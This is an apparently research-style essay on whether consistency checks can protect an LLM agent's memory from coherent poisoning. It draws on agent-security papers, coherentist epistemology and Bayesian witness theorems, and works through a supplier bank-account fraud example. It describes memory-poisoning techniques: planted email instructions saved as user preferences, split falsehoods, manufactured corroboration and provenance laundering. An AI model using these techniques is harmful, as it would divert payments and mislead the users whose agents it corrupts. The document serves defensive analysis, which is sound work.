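# Can consistency checking protect an agent's memory from coherent poisoning?

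## Agent memory, consistency checks and coherent poisoning

An agent with long-term memory keeps records in a memory store from one task to the next and reads them back when it decides what to do. The agent could be a bookkeeper with a filing cabinet, or an assistant program built around a large language model (a system trained to predict text) that answers email, pays bills or writes code and takes notes as it goes. In memory poisoning, an adversary plants records in the store so that the agent later believes or does what the adversary wants. Anyone who can get false records into the store can influence decisions that the agent makes much later.

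One defence is a consistency check, a rule that accepts, rejects or weights a stored claim by how well it agrees with other stored claims. The check can catch a lone falsehood when it contradicts something already stored, as it often does. But an adversary who can write several times can plant a coherent cluster, a set of claims that agree with one another and contradict little or nothing already stored. Two older lines of research bear on what a consistency check can still guarantee against such a cluster. Philosophers have long argued over whether agreement among beliefs is a sign of their truth, and computer scientists have worked out how many honest machines a network needs when others send false messages.

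### Writing, retrieving and acting

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of memory in language-model agents, describes the cycle with two equations. At each step the agent chooses an action

a = π(x, R(M, x), g)

where x is the current input (a user's message, say, or the output of a tool), M is the memory store, R is the function that retrieves records relevant to x, g stands for the agent's goals, and π is the policy, in practice usually a language model with a prompt. The store then changes:

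M′ = U(M, x, a, o, r)

where o is what came back from the environment and r is any reward signal. The update U does more than append. In a well-designed system it also summarises, merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes. A consistency check can sit inside U, where it decides what enters the store, or inside R, where it decides which stored records the agent gets to see.

Many systems retrieve records by similarity. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) uses a definition in which an encoder turns the query and every record into vectors, and the agent reads the k records whose vectors are closest in direction to the query's. This rule includes no check of a record's truth or origin, so a false record about a supplier's bank details matches a question about those details as closely as a true one does.

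*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four events that make an agent write to memory: someone explicitly tells it to remember something, a standing rule in its instructions tells it to save whatever seems important, its working context fills up and it condenses the history, or it finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model itself judges what is worth keeping, so text that the agent merely read on a web page can end up in memory. Even the explicit instruction need not come from the user, because the model receives all its input as one sequence of text and may mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction.

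### Why a false record does lasting harm

In a simple example from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an email includes an instruction to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address and presents it as the user's preference. An agent without memory that follows the instruction leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

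Memory poisoning is also easier for the attacker than ordinary prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the agent reads during a task and works only while that text is in the model's context. Memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues point out, needs one successful write. By the time the agent acts harmfully, the original message may be weeks old, and a filter on the current request will be checking only an ordinary request and a note in the agent's own words. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) add, in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, that examining a single input is no longer enough. The behaviour of an agent that has gathered many slightly biased records may drift before any one of them looks suspicious.

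False records also multiply, because the agent acts on what it retrieves and then records what it did. In what Yang and colleagues call propagation, later writes create new records that carry the planted content or rewrite harmless ones to include it. They suggest that several such records can make a malicious instruction look like an established requirement. If so, an adversary who writes a single record may eventually have a coherent cluster, mostly written by the agent under attack.

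Summarising makes the problem worse because it tends to remove details that might have led someone to doubt a claim. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory products that turn hedged remarks into definite claims. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related failure, in which an outside observation is later recalled as part of the user's history or as a confirmed procedure. Laundering is the general term for changing a record so that it no longer shows its untrusted origin.

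### A supplier and two bank accounts

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills. In January the user gives it a supplier's invoice that lists bank account A. The agent looks the supplier up in a business registry the same month, and the registry also lists A. The agent saves both facts in its memory.

In March, five notes arrive, all through one mailbox. One is a notice that the supplier moved to account B in February. Another encloses what appears to be a letter from the new bank, a third is a revised invoice showing B, and the other two are reminders to update the payment details. Each supports the claim that the supplier now uses B, and none conflicts with the January records, because a company can use A in January and B from February on.

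A channel is a route by which a record reaches the memory. The mailbox, the user, the registry and the agent's own notes are all channels. A store may hold many records that arrived through very few channels.

### Contradiction, majority and recorded reasons

People who propose to check memories for consistency can have quite different rules in mind. The supplier case separates them.

A contradiction check tests whether a new claim can be true together with what the store already holds. All five March notes pass it. If the check also assumes that account details stay the same until further notice, B does conflict with A, but the agent then needs a way to settle the conflict. A common one is to prefer the newest record, which here favours the notes. Du lists preferring newer records, ranking by source and flagging contradictions as separate measures, and they can give conflicting results.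 An adversary can also defeat the check by splitting a falsehood into parts. In an example from *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the adversary makes three remarks on separate occasions: there are two deployment environments, the new one is faster, and the new one has a certain address, which belongs to the adversary. Each remark is plausible by itself, and the harm appears when the agent retrieves them together and draws the conclusion.

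A majority check counts the records that support each account. If the January records count as votes on the account in use in March, B leads five to two; if they don't, B leads five to nil. Either way, the mailbox's version wins, provided that every record has a vote. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this manufactured corroboration, where an adversary plants several untrusted items to fake a consensus. It can work even without a deliberate count. Dash and colleagues describe attacks in which the adversary repeats a claim, word for word or in paraphrase, and the agent takes the repetition as a sign of importance when it condenses its history.

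The obvious repair is to count only independent sources, meaning sources whose errors have no common cause, so that one adversary cannot make them all wrong together. In Louck's examples, an internal registry and a bank's confirmation count as two sources, while two copies of the same web page count as one. Different wording or letterhead does not show that sources are independent. Independence can also fail without an adversary. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* that when agents share one store, an agent that restates a belief it has just retrieved adds agreement but no new evidence.

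Another test is support by recorded reasons, in which the agent traces a claim back to its original sources. This requires provenance, a record of which channel a claim came from and what it was derived from. A traces back to an invoice from the user and a registry lookup, while all five notes for B trace back to the same mailbox. Someone must still decide which sources are good enough, but the five notes no longer look like separate grounds.

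This test is only as reliable as the links it uses. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what influenced an agent from what supports its conclusion, because a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. A log showing that the agent read the five notes before it changed the payee would record an influence, not a justification. The test also depends on who writes the links. If notes can cite one another as reasons, an adversary can write a cluster of notes with supporting arguments as easily as one without them. If the system records the channel when each note is written, the adversary has to attack that mechanism or disguise the note's origin.

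### What the adversary can do

Whether a consistency check works depends on the attacker, and published work assumes very different attackers. An adequate description of the attacker must include what it can write, how often, through which channels, and what it knows about the memory store.

Gowda orders the known attacks by how much access the attacker has. The strongest attacker writes arbitrary text directly into the memory store. A weaker one can only send the agent ordinary queries and rely on it to save the exchange, and the weakest gets a single interaction. Dash and colleagues assume an outsider who cannot read or edit the memory, cannot pose as the user and does not know which model is running, but can place content in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent will process. Sharma (2026) assumes two stronger attackers in *SMSR*. One can insert entries directly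 into the database but lacks the key that the system uses to sign genuine entries. The other is a legitimate user whose entries carry valid signatures, and who can plant at most t of them. Both know how the agent works and how it retrieves entries.

The limit t applies to the number of planted records. The standard limit on corrupted channels is the fault bound f, the largest number of channels assumed to be dishonest or compromised. The March notes have t = 5 and f = 1, so a rule that tolerates one bad record fails against them, but a rule that tolerates one bad channel might work. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory with community endorsement, takes the second approach with people in place of channels. An adversary cannot promote a record alone if promotion requires more endorsements than the number of identities the adversary can hold, but the record can still be promoted if honest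 endorsers approve it by mistake.

The adversary has to know something about the store because a cluster must fit what is already there. In the supplier case, it needs to know little. Dating the change to February avoids a clash with the January records whatever account they show, so the adversary doesn't need to know A. It does need to know that the agent pays this supplier and roughly when the agent last had reason to look at the account details. From here on, this report assumes that the adversary controls the mailbox completely and can send as many notes through it as it likes, but cannot write to the registry or speak as the user.

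### What an integrity guarantee has to state

Experiments usually measure attack success rate, the share of trials in which the planted records produce the adversary's chosen result. Dash and colleagues count a success when the malicious instruction reaches the memory store, whereas Gowda multiplies the rate at which the agent retrieves a planted record by the rate at which it then acts on that record. Researchers have measured such rates for many attacks and defences, but a low rate describes only the attacks they tried. Incidents have also occurred in deployed products.

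An integrity guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated limits on the adversary, the system accepts no false claim or takes no harmful action because of one. Sharma defines a weaker form that allows a small probability of failure. A system is secure for the pair (t, δ) if, for every adversary that injects at most t records, the probability of a malicious response is at most δ. This guarantee is strong mainly because it covers every such adversary, including those using attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It does not cover an adversary who injects more than t records.

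Louck aims for a different guarantee, that no item from an untrusted outside source may cause a consequential action, such as a payment, without independent trusted corroboration or fresh authorisation from the user for that specific action. The agent may still hold false beliefs. It may store the claim about account B and even mention it, with its origin attached, as long as the claim doesn't cause a payment. The guarantee also assumes that a monitor correctly labels each record by the channel it arrived on. If someone takes over a trusted channel, the labels are wrong, and the conclusions the proof drew from them no longer follow.

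A memory system can trivially satisfy any such statement by accepting nothing. Li and colleagues test one such policy, which keeps every claim out of the shared store. It admits no falsehoods, but an agent that has to answer from that store alone cannot answer anything. Lin and colleagues therefore want the security conditions paired with a minimum level of performance on tasks that need memory, set above what the same agent achieves with its memory switched off. In the supplier example, an agent that never changes a payee is safe from the five notes, but it will also keep paying a closed account when a supplier really does move to a new one.

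### The April lookup

In April a payment to the supplier is due. The agent looks up the supplier in the registry again, and the registry still shows A. Since the adversary cannot write to the registry, the lookup is an anchor, meaning a record or observation that the adversary cannot write or alter.

The registry entry is also one record against five, and it doesn't strictly refute them, because registries can be out of date. A supplier that had changed banks in February could have sent the same five notes and failed to update its entry. A sixth note from the mailbox could claim that this is what happened.

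Which account should the agent pay, and what would justify relying on that answer? More generally, suppose an adversary can plant a coherent cluster of claims of any size through at most f channels. Can a rule based only on whether stored claims agree guarantee that the agent will not act on the falsehood, while still letting it act on true news? If not, what else must the agent know about where its records came from?

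## What the objections to coherentism show

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. If this view is right, and if justified beliefs are likely to be true, an agent could settle the question about account B by studying its own memory store. Philosophers have raised two standard objections. They mostly treated rival sets of beliefs as abstract possibilities, but an adversary who plants memories creates an actual rival set, and several respectable replies to the objections then fail.

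### The regress of reasons

Suppose someone asks the agent why it believes that the supplier uses account A. It can answer that the registry lists A. If asked why it trusts the registry, it can point to earlier lookups that turned out right, but then it must say why it trusts its records of those lookups. Van Cleve's *Why Coherence Is not Enough* sets out the possible responses. A sceptic concludes that no belief is justified. A foundationalist holds that some basic beliefs need no supporting reason. A "positist" lets the chain of reasons end in something that a person or a society simply posits, and an infinitist accepts that it never ends. A coherentist lets beliefs support one another.

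In its simplest form, coherentism relies on circular reasoning. Most coherentists avoid the circle by changing what has to be justified. According to Harvard University's *Lecture 17* (2025), almost all of them have been holists, who judge a whole system of beliefs by its coherence and consider each belief justified by its place in the system. Laurence BonJour developed a detailed version of this view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985).

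### More than the absence of contradiction

Statements can be consistent simply because they are unrelated, like statements about a supplier's bank, the boiling point of lead and the date of Easter. BonJour requires more than consistency for coherence, and Hauptli (2013) explains his conditions in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*. A coherent system contains no contradictions and few improbable combinations, such as believing a claim while also believing that it is very unlikely. Its beliefs support one another through many strong inferences. It does not divide into unconnected groups, and it leaves few anomalies unexplained.

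The March notes do well by this standard. A move to a new bank explains the revised invoice, the bank's letter makes the move more likely, and a supplier waiting for its money would be expected to send reminders. The April registry entry is an anomaly, but a sixth note saying that the registry is slow would explain it. The stricter standard therefore makes the adversary do more work, but only the kind that making up any story requires. Genuine records may even score worse, since real suppliers misdate invoices and forget to mention things.

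BonJour's conditions also leave open how to combine them into a score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that if coherence grows with the number of inferential links, a bigger system will tend to be more coherent just because it is bigger. An adversary could then gain by sending more notes. Dividing the number of links by the number of beliefs would instead favor an adversary who sends a few notes that refer to one another heavily.

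Checking consistency can also take a lot of computation. Hauptli quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who draws on work by Christopher Cherniak to argue that an ideal computer would need about twenty billion years to test 138 independent propositions for consistency with a truth table. That figure is for the crudest method in the worst case, and practical programs are far faster on many real problems. Still, an agent with thousands of notes will probably compare a new one only with the few it retrieves, so the adversary's cluster has to agree only with those few.

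### Rival systems, and someone to build them

The alternative systems objection begins by supposing that coherence is enough to justify a belief. For almost any claim, one can describe a coherent system that contains it and an equally coherent system that contains its denial. Someone who held either system would then have a justified belief, so coherence alone doesn't indicate which claim is true. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell makes a similar point against people who define truth itself as coherence, writing that a consistent fairy tale "is a different thing from truth, however elaborate it may be".

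A common reply, also given in the Harvard lecture, is to accept the result. If two people have very different but equally well-supported beliefs, perhaps each of them is justified, given everything else they believe. BonJour instead challenged the objection. He argued, according to *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (Hauptli, 2013), that a rival system counts only if somebody actually holds it and it stays coherent for a long time as new beliefs come in. He thought this requirement reduced the objection from indefinitely many rivals to the bare possibility of two, and he called the remaining objection very weak.

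An adversary with write access can meet much of this demand. It invents the rival system, and the agent holds that system once it relies on the stored notes. The rival system can share every true record about the company, its staff and its other suppliers and differ only in one bank account. BonJour was right that one cannot get a coherent system just by negating a few beliefs in another, and careless attackers will fail for that reason. But the philosophical case has two believers, each with a separate view of the world, while here an adversary is moving a single agent from one view to the other.

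### A store cut off from the world

The isolation objection starts from the fact that coherence is a relation among beliefs. Two people with the same beliefs have equally coherent beliefs, whatever they see and hear, so if coherence alone justifies beliefs, they are equally justified. The Harvard lecture illustrates this with Magic Feldman, a character who has all the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and all the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. On that view, he could be sitting in a seminar room and be fully justified in believing that he is running down a court.

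For a memory store, the objection becomes a short proof. Let M be the text in the store in April, and let C be any check that reads only M. In an honest history, the supplier moved to B in February, sent the five notes and forgot to update the registry. In a fraudulent history, the supplier still uses A and an adversary sent the same notes, word for word. M is identical in the two histories, so C(M) is too. The check must therefore either allow payment to B in both histories, which pays the adversary in the fraudulent one, or block it in both, which rejects a real change in the honest one.

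A more sophisticated C does not help, because the proof depends only on what C reads. Labeling each record with its channel doesn't distinguish these two histories either, because an honest supplier might have used the same mailbox. But the labels do give the agent a good reason to try another channel before paying.

Russell described the limiting case in an earlier lecture of the same book. He pointed out that it is logically possible that the world began five minutes ago, with people who "remember" a past that never happened. Everything that makes up a memory belief exists now, and the belief can logically exist even if the remembered event never occurred. Russell thought the hypothesis tenable but uninteresting, and used it only to analyse what remembering is.

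Russell's case is less remote for an agent whose memory is stored in a file. Somebody who can replace the file between two tasks can give the agent an entirely false history, as coherent as they have the patience to make it. The adversary in the supplier case is much weaker because it cannot change the January records or the registry. Any protection the agent has comes from limits of this kind. The agent cannot discover those limits by reading its records, because in Russell's case the records could include a convincing but false account of how well protected they are.

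### Input that keeps arriving

BonJour answered the isolation objection by requiring input. Under his Observation Requirement, quoted in *Coherentism Discomposed* (Haack, 1992), a justified system must attribute high reliability to a reasonable variety of "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs. These are beliefs that a person does not infer from anything, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk they are looking at. BonJour still justifies the belief about the book by other beliefs: that it arose spontaneously and by sight, that the lighting was normal, and that beliefs that arise this way are usually true. An agent could justify the answer from its April lookup similarly, using premises about how the answer arrived, whether the connection was sound and how often the registry is right.

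He then argued that a system is likely to correspond to reality if it stays coherent and stable over the long run while continuing to meet the requirement. New observations keep coming in, and a badly mistaken picture should sooner or later clash with some of them. If it never does, the best explanation is that the picture is roughly correct.

When an adversary supplies some of the input, this argument holds only to the extent that other input reaches the agent by routes the adversary doesn't control. If all news about the supplier comes through the mailbox, long coherence shows only that the adversary has kept writing. If the agent also consults the registry, and the supplier's staff eventually telephone about their missing money, the adversary has to explain away each new observation, and that should get harder. BonJour could wait for the long run, since he was asking what people may believe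 on the whole. But the agent's payment is due in April, the telephone call may come in June, and by then the bank transfer may be impossible to reverse.

The adversary can also benefit from waiting. If it plants account B a year before a large invoice, the record of B will have been stable for a year when the invoice arrives. The adversary can interfere with the agent's own observations too. If one of the notes gives a new telephone number for the supplier's accounts office, the agent will reach an accomplice when it calls to confirm the change, and it may well record the call as independent confirmation.

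Haack found that the requirement is ambiguous. It could mean that the system must contain beliefs that some of its beliefs come from observation. A coherentist can accept this because it is a condition on beliefs alone, but it doesn't guarantee any input from the world. The requirement could also mean that some beliefs must actually come from observation. This guarantees input, but justification then no longer depends only on relations among beliefs, so the theory is no longer coherentist. Haack notes that BonJour first claims "at least apparent input from the world" and later drops the qualification "at least apparent" when his argument about truth requires actual input.

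A memory store can have this gap, because a note saying that the agent looked up the supplier and found B is not itself a lookup. Laundering depends on that difference. A check that requires a record of an observation will accept a forged record. The agent needs the observation itself, or a log of it that the adversary could not have written.

BonJour came to agree. In *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), he concedes that coherentist input may be a "mere semblance" and that the alternative systems objection returns in full, since any number of rival systems can each include the belief that it satisfies the Observation Requirement. He had earlier answered that invented systems would fail in use because the spontaneous beliefs they predict would not occur. He now saw that a person can notice this only by being directly aware of which beliefs occur, and a pure coherentist is not entitled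 to appeal to such awareness.

### How likely is a deceiver?

Even in 1985 BonJour accepted that some false hypotheses fit the evidence perfectly. The stock example is a demon who feeds someone a consistent stream of false experiences. Hauptli (2013), in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*, reproduces the probability argument he used against it. Applied to the supplier, with E standing for the records in the store, it compares two explanations:

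P(fraud | E) / P(move | E) = [P(E | fraud) / P(E | move)] × [P(fraud) / P(move)]

The first ratio on the right compares how well the explanations predict the records, and the other compares how likely they were beforehand. BonJour granted that a well-chosen sceptical hypothesis can predict the evidence at least as well as the truth does. The outcome then depends on the prior probabilities, and he argued that a demon with exactly the right wishes to produce such orderly experiences is extremely improbable. The philosopher William Alston objected that it would be "child's play" to build a suitable motive into the demon hypothesis.

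The fraud hypothesis doesn't require an added motive, because fraudsters want the money. How common they are is an empirical question. Suppose one in four emailed notices of this kind is fraudulent, which gives odds of one to three. If a forger would send all five notes just as readily as a real supplier, the first ratio is 1 and the odds stay at one to three however well the notes agree. A one-in-four chance of paying a thief is far too high for a large invoice. BonJour's defence of coherence assumed that deceivers are rare, but adversaries who attack memory stores for profit will target the stores where deception is profitable.

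### Giving memories some credit

C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that whatever someone remembers is slightly credible just because they remember it, and that mutual support, which he called congruence, can greatly raise that credibility. A set of claims is congruent if each is more probable given the others than it is alone. Lewis compared memories to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. They could have told so many false stories that they would be unlikely to hit on the same one by chance.

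One author wrote all five notes, so their agreement requires no coincidence. Lewis relied on the witnesses being independent, as did BonJour when he borrowed the example, and probability theorems make this condition precise. Lewis's initial credit raises another problem, because if a record earns it just by being in memory, so does a planted record. Lewis was thinking of human recollection, which other people cannot ordinarily write to.

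Van Cleve thinks Lewis's slight credit is too little even without an adversary. Agreement among witnesses counts only if they really testified, and it would count for little if the trial turned out to have taken place in a novel. He argues that we therefore need firm knowledge that the reports occurred, unless their occurrence can support our beliefs whether or not we know of it. I think this is one of the most useful points in the debate for a memory store.

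A record that the user confirmed B by telephone may fit everything else in the store, but it supports B only if the call took place.

Another question is which records deserve any initial credit. The philosopher Catherine Elgin once gave some to anything a person actually believes. She later gave perception extra weight because systems that trust perception remain coherent as new perceptions arrive. Van Cleve replies that the same might be true of a fantasist with a one-track mind, whose new fantasies keep agreeing with the old ones. Likewise, the mailbox's April notes will agree with its March notes as long as the same person writes them.

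How well a claim fits the others also depends on background generalisations. Following Russell's later work, Van Cleve argues that one fact makes another probable only given general laws, which people learn from remembered facts. In the supplier case, the relevant generalisations might be that companies announce new bank details by email and that registries run months behind. If these are in the same writable store, the adversary can plant them before adding the claim about B, and the check will then test that claim against the planted generalisations.

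### A crossword with forged clues

In Haack's own theory, foundherentism, a belief is justified by both experience and mutual support among beliefs. She compares this to a crossword, where the clues stand for experience and the filled-in entries for other beliefs. The University of Southampton's *Justification* points out that a solver can't just write in any set of words that fit the grid. In *Reply to BonJour*, Haack (1997) makes justification depend on how well the evidence supports the belief, how secure the reasons are independently of that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has.

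The five notes support B strongly, but they do badly on the other two criteria. The agent thinks the letter comes from the supplier's new bank mainly because it assumes that the supplier has a new bank, which is the claim in question. The evidence is also thin, because nobody has asked the supplier through a route that the mailbox's owner cannot influence. So the agent would do better here to follow Haack's theory than to count agreeing records.

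Haack's crossword analogy still depends on genuine clues. Haack accepts that if there were an evil demon "our standards of justification would break down", but she regards that kind of scepticism as idle. A person who forges a few of the clues is a more practical worry. If the forger rewrites only some of the clues for one corner, a solver may notice that the crossing words no longer fit, but if the forger rewrites all of them, the wrong words will fit together perfectly.

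### Later defences

By 1999 BonJour was calling coherentism "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless" (quoted in *Coherentism*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* says it is now a minority position among epistemologists. It still has able defenders, including Ted Poston, who combines explanatory coherence with a form of conservatism. On this view, as Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* explains, the mere fact that someone believes something gives it some merit. A memory system that adopted this rule would again give credit to planted records, whatever the rule's value as an account of human belief.

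Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is closer to something one could program. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as a problem of dividing claims into accepted and rejected ones so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible. A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, competing hypotheses count against each other, and an explanation loses coherence as it needs more hypotheses. On a rough count, two explanations tie in the supplier case. One is that the supplier moved to B and the registry is out of date. The other is that a forger is using the mailbox and the supplier still uses A. Each uses two hypotheses to explain all six records, the five notes and the registry entry, and further notes from the mailbox would support both equally.

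That improves on a majority vote, but the agent gets the tie only if it considers forgery as a possible explanation. If it merely compares "the account is A" with "the account is B", the first leaves five notes unexplained and B wins. Thagard also gives reports of observation some acceptability of their own, so his theory isn't purely coherentist. For an agent, the observation is that a note saying B arrived, and "the account is B" is a hypothesis about why it arrived.

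The Harvard lecture also mentions the option of counting experiences, along with beliefs, as members of the system. Magic Feldman's system is then incoherent, because his experiences of a philosopher's life clash with his beliefs about basketball. The corresponding memory design would require stored claims to agree with fresh lookups as well as with one another. This could work well, but the protection would come only from lookups that the adversary cannot forge or redirect.

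### Justified and still planted

BonJour granted that the victims of a perfect deceiver would be as responsible in their beliefs as anyone else. An agent that pays B after weighing everything in its store might be blameless in the same sense, but the company would still have lost its money. The reply that each believer is justified by her own system may be correct about justification, but it has little value for security, because an integrity guarantee concerns what the agent accepts or does when the claim is false.

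A guarantee can also hold when the agent has no justification to offer. Van Cleve discusses external conditions of knowledge, which count whether or not the person knows that they are met. If engineers let a payee change only after an authenticated registry lookup, that rule protects the company even if the agent knows nothing about it. The regress of reasons then stops at the engineers' assumptions, including the fault bound f. These assumptions are posits in van Cleve's terms. A security proof with openly stated posits can remain useful for as long as they are true, though stopping there will not satisfy a philosopher who wants to answer the sceptic.

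Some of the philosophical dispute does not apply to an agent's memory. BonJour's main remaining disagreement with Haack was about how raw sensory experience, which is not made of statements, can support a statement. A registry's reply is already a statement when the agent receives it, so the only questions are where it came from and whether it is correct.

The objections count against coherence as a sufficient ground for belief, but they leave consistency a modest role, because a contradiction can still be a sign that something is wrong. Lecture notes from UC Davis describe an ancient version of the check. The sceptic Carneades would act on a convincing impression in trivial matters, but for weightier decisions he wanted to be sure that no other impression conflicted with it. An agent could sensibly do the same before paying a large invoice, provided that it treats a conflict as a reason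 to investigate. If it simply rejects whatever fits worst, it may throw out the registry's record once the five notes are in the store.

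## When agreement between reports raises the probability of a claim

The standard example of agreement that supports a claim is still C. I. Lewis's case of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Probability theory gives how much their agreement supports the claim, and under what conditions.

### Multiplying independent reports

Let H be the claim that the supplier now uses account B. Let r be the chance that a source reports H if H is true, and q the chance that it reports H if H is false. As in the earlier comparison of fraud with a genuine move, the reports multiply the odds of H by P(reports | H) / P(reports | not H), which is called the likelihood ratio. For a single report it is r/q. Now suppose that n sources all report H and are conditionally independent, which means that, given the truth or falsity of H, one source's report makes no difference to the chance of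 another's. The chances then multiply, to rⁿ if H is true and qⁿ if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is

(r/q)ⁿ

With r = 0.9 and q = 0.1, one report multiplies the odds by 9 and five reports multiply them by 59,049. Even with poor sources, for which r = 0.6 and q = 0.4, ten reports multiply the odds by about 58.

Agreement on a specific detail is stronger evidence. Suppose the supplier could be using any of 101 accounts, all equally likely, and each witness names the right one half the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. For any particular account, r is 0.5 and q is 0.005, so each report has a ratio of 100. One report raises the odds for the account it names from 1:100 to 1:1, and a second report naming the same account raises them to 100:1. A matching account number is therefore excellent evidence that the witnesses didn't make independent mistakes, but it isn't evidence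 against both reports having the same author.

### Worthless reports and copied reports

Agreement among independent witnesses does not raise the probability of H if each report alone would leave it unchanged. *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston 2021) shows that a single report leaves the probability unchanged exactly when r = q. The ratio in the formula is then 1 for one report and 1ⁿ = 1 for n reports. BonJour thought that Lewis had asked for too much, and that enough agreement would establish the witnesses' story even if no single witness deserved any belief. On the usual reading, a witness deserves no belief when their report alone leaves the probability of H unchanged, so BonJour was wrong. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extended the argument to witnesses who report different things that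 fit together.

Poston accepts the theorem but rejects the lesson people have drawn from it. One night he noticed an odd shadow in his young son's bedroom. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old daughter, who often pretended to see animals, said it too. None of these events made him act on its own, but together they led him to empty the room, and he found a snake. Poston concludes that noticing how reports fit together can change how much weight each one deserves. This seems right about how people revise their assumptions, and it is a good reason for an agent to compare its records. But the adversary's notes will also fit together, so the agent still has to consider what else could have produced the pattern.

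*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* explains why Huemer withdrew his earlier refutation of coherentism. He now requires only that, after one witness has asserted H, the other is more likely to agree if H is true than if it is false. This is a weaker condition than conditional independence. Suppose two witnesses each assert H half the time, whether or not it is true. If H is true, they either both assert it or both stay silent, and if H is false, exactly one of them asserts it. Either report alone is worthless, but together they prove H. Two silences would also prove H. Huemer avoids this awkward result by calling a report worthless only if it leaves the probability of H unchanged when the other witness fails to agree.

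The example depends on the assumption that false reports tend not to occur together. But planted reports come in groups, because someone who has written one false note about B will probably write another. The more likely it is that an adversary wrote the first note, the harder it is to meet Huemer's condition.

Copying removes the value of agreement even when the original report is good. Lewis, quoted by Olsson, thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth if they "fudged their stories into agreement". Suppose one source speaks and the others always repeat it. All n reports then agree on H with probability r if H is true and q if it is false, so the ratio is r/q however large n is. If a second source instead copies the first only half the time and otherwise reports for itself, the ratio for its agreement is (0.5 + 0.5r)/(0.5 + 0.5q). With the earlier values, that is about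 1.7 instead of 9. Adding more such sources would still raise the odds without limit, but more slowly.

### Why no coherence score tracks the truth

Many consistency checks score how well the contents of the records fit together and assign more trust to records that fit better, without estimating r or q. Philosophers call such a score truth conducive if a more coherent set of claims is always more probable, other things being equal.

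The overlap measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is, so any set of identical claims gets the maximum score of 1. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, so agreement on a more specific claim scores higher. If B had a 1% chance beforehand, five notes that name B score 1 on overlap and 100 million on Shogenji's measure. Neither score depends on who wrote the notes. Huemer objects to the general idea that coherence depends on content alone, because a witness who says something twice would then be as coherent as two independent witnesses who each say it once.

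Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth conducive. Their example is a detective who has strong evidence against a Mr Dunnit, but also one credible witness who saw Dunnit two hundred miles away. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent, but the larger set contains more claims and so is less likely to be entirely true. Trenton Merricks, in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepts this point about probability but replies that the argument depends on judging the whole system at once. In *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), Charles Cross concludes that Klein and Warfield's argument does not count against BonJour's theory, which concerned beliefs that a person has actually held for some time.

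According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luc Bovens and Olsson found a more basic fault. Someone who receives a new report gains evidence as well as a new claim, so the larger set of claims can be more probable once the calculation includes the reports. In the supplier case, a sixth note saying that the registry is slow would correspond to the twin. The note helps only if its arrival is evidence that the registry is slow. If the sender would have written it whether or not the registry was slow, Klein and Warfield's arithmetic still applies, and "the supplier uses B and the registry is slow" is less probable than "the supplier uses B".

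Even after this correction, no score can be right every time. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, present a theorem that they had also argued for in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They grant the coherentist conditionally independent sources, all equally and partly reliable, each reporting a different claim. Write x for q/r, so that x is near 0 for good sources and near 1 for bad ones, and let wᵢ be the prior probability that exactly i of the n claims are false. If i claims are false, the chance of receiving all n reports is rⁿxⁱ. Given the reports, the probability that every claim is true is therefore

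w₀ / (w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + wₙxⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims, S and T, which each have a 5% prior chance of being entirely true. The prior chances of one, two and three false claims are 30%, 10% and 55% for S, and 20%, 70% and 5% for T. With good sources (x = 0.1), the reports raise the probability that every claim is true to 61% for S and 65% for T. With poor sources (x = 0.5), they raise it to 17% for S and only 15% for T. The order changes because good sources leave a single false claim as the main alternative, and that is more likely in S. Poor sources also leave a substantial chance of two false claims, which is much more likely in T. A score that depends only on the prior probabilities of the claims ranks S and T the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

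Bovens and Hartmann think the assumption to give up is that any two sets can be compared for coherence. Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, points out that a measure could also escape by scoring S and T equally. His own theorem, which appears as well in his book *Against Coherence* (2005), needs just two witnesses who both assert H. Each is fully reliable with probability ρ. Otherwise the witness is guessing, and asserts H with a chance equal to its prior probability h whether or not it is true. After both have spoken, the probability of H is

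(h + ρ(1 − h))² / (h + ρ²(1 − h))

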